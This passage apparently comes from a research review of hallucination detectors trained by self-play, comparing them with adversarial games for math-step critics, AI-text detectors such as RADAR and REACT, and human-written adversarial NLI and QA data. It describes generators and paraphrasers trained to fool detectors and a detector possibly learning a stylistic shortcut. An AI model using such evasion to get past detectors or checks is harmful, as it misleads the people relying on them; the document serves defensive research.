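where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so errors become rarer when *J* is above zero and more common when it is below. In the first case, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code.

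If a share *m* of a detector's training labels on some kind of claim is wrong, *J* is 1 − 2*m*, and learning reverses once more than half are wrong. This can't happen for faithful claims as a whole, because HSP adds one faithful claim for every claim labelled hallucinated. Even in the last row of the table, only 37.5% of faithful claims would be mislabelled. But it could happen for a narrower kind of faithful claim that is common among the leftovers and rare in the faithful half, and the detector would then learn to flag that kind of claim.

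Experiments with wrong answer keys give mixed support to this explanation. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They used a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong, after removing the 16% of answers that were correct. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on correct ones. When only a tenth of the answers were wrong, accuracy was only 1.5% lower. Natural annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% in a second task, which was to translate questions into database queries.

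Wrong labels do harm training, but Zhu and Kang's model was still more accurate after training than before, even when every answer in its training data was wrong. Its accuracy fell below the starting point only when the answers were random numbers. HSP's detector may be more vulnerable because it has only two possible verdicts, so a wrong label always rewards the wrong one.

The detector could also have learned a shortcut. With a fixed generator, the same base model writes both halves of the training data, one with instructions to be wrong and the other with instructions to stick to the passages. If the two prompts produce recognizable differences in style, those differences remain throughout training because the generator doesn't change, and the detector can get better at spotting them while getting worse at checking sources. The losses averaged 14.7 points on the four summarization datasets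 and 6.9 on the others, which loosely fits the idea that the detector had come to rely on some feature of HotpotQA answers.

It may also have been a bad run, since reinforcement learning can become unstable and Yang and colleagues ran the comparison only once. They did not check the fixed generator's second-round claims by hand, and they don't say whether those claims had to pass HSP's gates. Reading a sample of the claims and repeating the run a few times would help a lot to identify the cause.

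### Fine-tuned detectors outside their training data

HSP's detector starts with ordinary fine-tuning, so it may have the same problems on new data as other fine-tuned detectors. Huang and Lane tested several such detectors on SHAM-Bench, which combines 6,461 examples from six human-annotated datasets and covers six tasks. They found that a detector's output tends to follow the share of hallucinations in its training data.

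The PsiloQA detector was trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained a hallucination. Its F1 for locating hallucinated words was 0.556 on a question-answering dataset where hallucinations are common, but 0.072 on RAGTruth's question answering, where they are rare. It flagged far too much text there. The detector trained on RAGTruth, whose summaries contain few hallucinated words, marked too few words on summarization datasets that contain many more.

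The RAGTruth-trained detector still had the highest overall F1, at 0.518, but two of the six tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth data and a third includes some. On the other three (open-ended questions, biographies and translation), it averaged 0.373. GPT-5-mini, which Huang and Lane prompted to reason but did not fine-tune, averaged 0.454 on those three, and its scores varied much less across all six.

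The same tendency may have helped HSP on LLM-AggreFact. Half of the self-play claims are hallucinated, and 42% of the claims in the cleaned benchmark are unsupported, so a detector could score higher there just by flagging more claims. Seo and colleagues had balanced the classes before correcting the labels.

Detectors that use a language model's activations do even worse on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* compared five of them on responses from Llama-2-7B. Their AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.80 on RAGTruth, but from 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Guessing would give 0.50. Most also did little better than guessing when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another.

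This is partly because activations make the task easy to recognize. A simple classifier could use them to identify prompts from RAGTruth's data-to-text task with perfect accuracy. A detector that relies on this cue has no useful signal on other tasks.

HSP is less affected, since its scores rose on most of the LLM-AggreFact datasets. Pandit and colleagues' HaluCheck also improved on datasets it was not trained on, though its scores stayed close to chance on two of the three. Neither result shows that training on adversarial errors transfers better than training on ordinary ones, because neither team used these datasets to test an otherwise identical detector trained on the same number of ordinary errors.

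### When natural errors are rare

Hallucinations are common in both of HSP's benchmarks but can be much rarer in practice, as in the 1,161 authentic peer reviews from *HalluPeer*. Those reviews came from the NeurIPS conference, while the fine-tuned detectors were trained only on errors inserted into reviews from another conference, ICLR.

| Detector | Reviews with hallucinations flagged (out of 20) | Other reviews flagged (out of 1,141) | Precision |
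|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

The published counts confirm that the unit is the whole review. Precision was also low in a separate check, in which annotators examined 200 consecutive cases that a fine-tuned detector had flagged in a larger collection of authentic reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%). Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

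Fine-tuning on synthetic errors also improved detection of natural ones. Both Qwen models caught more hallucinations and raised fewer false alarms after fine-tuning. A lower detection threshold can't explain this, because it wouldn't reduce false alarms. The larger model's perfect recall is uncertain, since a detector that catches 20 out of 20 hallucinations could have a true recall as low as 83%.

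The low precision is mainly due to how rare hallucinations are in the authentic reviews. On synthetic NeurIPS reviews, half of which appear to contain a hallucination, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.86. Those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 13%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would fall to about 10% if only 1.7% of the reviews contained a hallucination, as in the authentic set. Its actual false alarm rate on the authentic reviews was higher, at 22.1%, and its F1 was only 0.14.

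*HalluPeer* suggests using the detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. The screen would cut the number of reviews they need to check from 1,161 to 272. If Claude Opus 4.7 made the final decisions and judged each review as it did in the test, it would still miss three hallucinations, so the screen would save money without finding more errors.

HSP's gains can also become losses when hallucinations are rarer. On RAGTruth's question answering, where about 18% of responses contain a hallucination, the reasoning detector's F1 was 69.7 with RLVR and 71.1 with three rounds of self-play. Its false alarm rate also rose, from about 5.7% to 8.2%. If only 2% of responses contained a hallucination and these rates stayed the same, self-play would lower F1 from about 30 to 26. The plain Qwen detector's false alarm rate barely changed after self-play, so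 self-play would still raise its F1, from about 35 to 36.

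## What similar games did for other text classifiers

Few researchers have trained a hallucination detector against a generator that learns. Similar games are more common for classifiers that detect AI-written text or wrong steps in mathematical reasoning, and several teams have paid people to play the adversary in reading tasks. Some of these experiments are larger or better controlled than the ones on hallucination. But their labels don't mean the same thing as hallucination labels, which limits what we can infer from them about hallucination detectors.

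### Wrong steps in mathematical reasoning

In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then writes a short critique and a verdict. Its opponent, the "sneaky generator", takes a correct step, picks one of five kinds of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to include that error. Both start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers say the method needs no manual labelling of steps, but they first trained both models on examples from PRM800K, a dataset of steps labelled by people.

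A rewritten step may still be correct, so the researchers test how it affects the rest of the solution. They have a language model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. They use the pair in the game only if the model reaches the right final answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and in none from the rewritten one.

This test is strict. If the model makes four attempts after a harmless rewrite that leaves its success rate at 75%, it would fail all four, and the rewrite would pass the test, only 0.4% of the time. But the test measures damage, which isn't quite the same as incorrectness. An error that the model notices and repairs in half its attempts would pass only about 6% of the time, while a true but misleading step could pass easily.

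The test works because each problem has a known final answer. Claims about a document usually don't lead to an answer that can be checked. If a summary falsely says that Anna Visser sold the sea chart to the museum, the rest of the summary can still be correct.

If the critic accepts a wrong step that passes the validity test, the generator gets +1 and the critic gets −1. If the critic catches it, the signs reverse. The generator also gets −1 for a step that fails the test. The generator can earn the full reward for an error that the critic never catches, as in Juneja and colleagues' game but not in Hallucination Self-Play (HSP).

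After the first round, the updated generator beat the updated critic in only 13.2% of games, but it beat the older critic in 32.5%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore produced the second round of data from games against the older critic, then retrained that critic on the data from both rounds. Its accuracy on ProcessBench, a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, was 77.7%. When the two updated models played each other instead, accuracy was 72.0%, below the 76.8% reached after one round. HSP's detector also got worse when it kept training against a generator that had fallen behind. Each result comes from a single comparison, but together they suggest that training against a weak opponent can make a classifier worse.

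Self-play raised accuracy on ProcessBench from 70.8% to 77.7%. Of that 6.9-point gain, 6.0 points came in the first round, before the generator had learned from any game. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on valid wrong steps, not from a generator that had adapted to the critic. The second round mattered more on PRM800K, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.8% in the first round and to 75.8% in the second.

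The separate results for correct and wrong steps show what changed. DeltaBench, the third test, contains much longer reasoning than the critic's training data.

| Critic | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
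| Round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the first round of self-play mainly made the critic more likely to call a step wrong. After the second, it was more accurate on both correct and wrong steps than before self-play, which a lower threshold for calling steps wrong can't explain. On DeltaBench, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, which the researchers present as generalization to long reasoning. All of that gain came from fewer false alarms. The critic got better at separating correct steps from wrong ones, but it caught fewer of the wrong ones than it had at the start.

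Another experiment supports including a validity check in the generator's reward. Over two rounds, the share of rewritten steps that ruined the solution rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. When the researchers left failed rewrites out of the generator's training, so that it no longer learned to avoid them, the share fell to 12.1%. None of the experiments kept the generator fixed for both rounds or withheld any of the five error types from training.

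### Text written by AI

A detector of AI-written text judges whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. It has no source document to compare the passage with, so it relies largely on style. People who want to evade such detectors often have another language model paraphrase the text.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector against a paraphraser, which they believed nobody had done before. They took 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue the opening of each one. The paraphraser rewrites these continuations, and its reward is the probability that the detector gives to a human author. The detector then trains on the human text, the original AI text and the paraphrases, and the cycle repeats. If *D* is the detector's probability that a person wrote a text, its loss is

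$$L=-\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(x_m)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(G(x_m))\big)$$

where *x*<sub>h</sub> is human text, *x*<sub>m</sub> is AI text and *G*(*x*<sub>m</sub>) is its paraphrase. There are two AI texts for every human one, so setting λ to 0.5 gives both classes equal weight.

The table shows AUROC averaged over four datasets and eight language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the unseen paraphraser, took no part in training.

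| Detector | No paraphrasing | RADAR's own paraphraser | Unseen paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| Best other detector in each setting | 0.904 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR did best against the attack it had trained on, but it also resisted the new paraphraser far better than the other detectors. In exchange, it scored slightly lower on ordinary AI text. This tradeoff may be avoidable, since raising λ to 0.6 in one version improved the scores both with and without paraphrasing. The other detectors used different methods and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game.

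RADAR's detectors transferred unevenly to text from other language models. On text from LLaMA-7B, a detector trained on Vicuna-7B's text reached 95.0% of the AUROC of one trained on LLaMA-7B's own text. With the two models swapped, the figure was 68.2%, an AUROC of only about 0.62. All eight RADAR detectors had trained on text from models weaker than GPT-4, yet five of them beat an older OpenAI detector on GPT-4's text, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.915.

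*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) applies the idea to detectors with very little training data. Its system, REACT, prompts a language model to rewrite each training text so that it seems human-written. The language model doesn't change during training, but its prompt includes two examples from a growing pool of texts, the most human-like and the most machine-like. A second classifier chooses these examples and learns to match the detector's classifications as training goes on.

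The researchers compared REACT with ordinary fine-tuning of the same small model, RoBERTa-Base. The accuracies below are averages over four datasets. The attack success rate is the share of correctly detected AI texts that get past the detector after an attack, averaged over four attacks. This rate excludes the RAID dataset, because there are no published RAID results for ordinary fine-tuning on the two smallest training sets.

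| Training examples | Accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Accuracy, REACT | REACT's lead | Attack success, plain fine-tuning | Attack success, REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 8.6 | 26.0% | 5.3% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 93.1% | 6.8 | 15.0% | 5.2% |
| 128 | 90.2% | 94.1% | 3.9 | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 94.9% | 96.4% | 1.4 | 11.1% | 6.3% |

The lead in accuracy nearly disappears as the number of ordinary examples grows. Part of the early lead probably comes from having more training text, since every rewrite is an extra example. With 32 examples, a version that prompted for human-like rewrites without showing examples from the pool reached 85.7% and kept less than half of the lead.

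Weak rewrites could make the detector worse than plain fine-tuning did. On RAID with 256 examples, the version without the pool missed 61.7% of attacks, compared with 28.5% for plain fine-tuning and 20.1% for the full system.

REACT's advantage held up much better on a new dataset. Duan and colleagues trained detectors on the OUTFOX dataset and tested them on HC3. REACT's accuracy stayed between 85% and 87% for every training size, while plain fine-tuning averaged 52.4%. This is the strongest sign of transfer in these experiments, although it comes from a single pair of datasets. Adversarial training alone doesn't explain REACT's result, because another adversarially trained detector, GREATER, averaged 51.6%. A retrained RADAR scored 35.4%, but its score didn't vary between runs or across the four training sizes, which suggests a fault in the experiment.

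These systems need no validity check because a passage rewritten by a language model is AI-written whether or not its meaning has changed. REACT even rewrites human texts during training and labels the rewrites as AI-written. Rewriting a hallucination, however, can make it agree with the source. Suppose a generator rewrites the false claim "In 2019 Anna Visser sold a sea chart to the museum" as "In 2019 the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser." The new sentence is still AI-written, but the source supports it, so it is no longer a hallucination.

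The two tasks also depend on different features of the text. An authorship detector should use wording and rhythm, which a hallucination detector should mostly ignore. If a paraphraser learned to write exactly as people do, an authorship detector would do no better than chance, but a hallucination detector could still check the text against the source.

### When people play the adversary

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people try to fool models at natural language inference, the task behind older entailment-based hallucination detectors. The task's labels are the closest to those of hallucination detection. A passage can entail a claim, contradict it or leave it open, and a detector would flag the claim in the last two cases.

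Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, then tried to write a claim that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model misclassified a claim, two other people checked the claim's label, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and started another round. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples.

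The models disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of claims, but the checkers confirmed the label in only about half of those cases, so the checks removed the rest. People evidently also write many doubtful claims when their pay depends on fooling a model.

The results for BERT, an early language model, show how much training on one round helped with the next. Each round's test set contains only confirmed claims that fooled the model used in that round, which was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the others. MNLI is an ordinary test of the same task. Random guessing on the adversarial tests would score 33%.

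| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

Training on one round greatly improved accuracy on that round's test but helped much less on later ones. After training on two rounds of adversarial data, BERT still scored at about chance on the third, and its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on datasets of equal size, replacing some ordinary examples with adversarial ones. Accuracy rose by 9 to 28 points on the adversarial claims and barely changed on ordinary ones.

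They also used stress tests that other researchers had designed around particular difficulties, the closest thing here to a test by error type. With the adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and by four or five points on antonyms. It barely changed on negation or misleading word overlap. The largest gain was on a kind of difficulty that was common in the training data, where numbers appeared in 38% of the first-round claims that the researchers analysed and 32% of the second-round ones.

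The training also did not reliably teach the model to use the passage. After training on all the training data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4% on the last two rounds. A version given no passages scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests are hard, but it also means that a model can learn from adversarial claims while making little use of the passages.

### A randomized comparison

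Writers who try to fool a model might differ from other writers in skill or effort. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by assigning workers at random. Some wrote questions to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, and the rest wrote ordinary questions. All worked from the same passages for the same basic pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. Each label marks where the answer appears in the passage, rather than whether a claim has support.

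The researchers built training sets of equal size and repeated each experiment ten times. They tested the models on adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* (2020), which annotators had written to fool three progressively stronger models, and on 12 other datasets from outside the training domain. The table lists one of these 12, DROP, separately because it was also built adversarially. The figures show the average share of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right.

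| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | DROP | Eleven other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 24.4% | 45.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 33.5% | 38.1% | 43.0% |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores on adversarial tests but lowered them on most ordinary ones. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model lowered scores on the ordinary datasets by nearly five points and didn't raise them on the adversarial ones. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding.

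Selection also changed what the questions were about. In the validation set, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Workers probably noticed that BERT was good at questions about dates and stopped asking them. A generator trained on a detector's verdicts is likewise rewarded for avoiding the kinds of error the detector catches, even if they are common in practice.

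Mixing in existing data reduced the damage. When the researchers added each set to 23,100 existing examples, models trained with the full adversarial set scored only 1.3 points lower on the eleven datasets than models trained with the ordinary set, and they still scored about eight points higher on the adversarial tests.

A later study, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), argues that these experiments stopped too early. It extended the collection of inference examples to 20 rounds, because many rounds together should cover more of the task. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test than models trained on ordinary examples. The study used a small set of passages, so it is weaker evidence about new domains, but it suggests that the narrowness of adversarial data depends partly on the number of rounds.

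### Where the comparison breaks down

In all three cases, adversarial training helped most against errors or attacks like those in the training data. Its effect elsewhere was less predictable. REACT improved substantially on HC3, the mathematics critic had mixed results on long reasoning, and many of the question-answering models got worse. HSP's modest and uneven gains outside its training data are consistent with these results.

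The cases are less useful for predicting how much a hallucination detector could improve, because each has a way to determine the correct label that HSP lacks. The mathematics game has final answers, the authorship game has a record of who wrote what, and the inference game has human checkers. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, argue that an attack on a fact-checker is effective only if the claim stays fluent and keeps its correct label. HSP has to enforce these conditions with gates that recognize only some kinds of hallucination.

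The human writers in the inference game also had to produce both false claims that looked true and true claims that looked false. HSP's generator learns to write only false claims, and the faithful ones come from a model that isn't trained to fool the detector. The detector therefore isn't deliberately trained on true claims that are easy to mistake for hallucinations, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.
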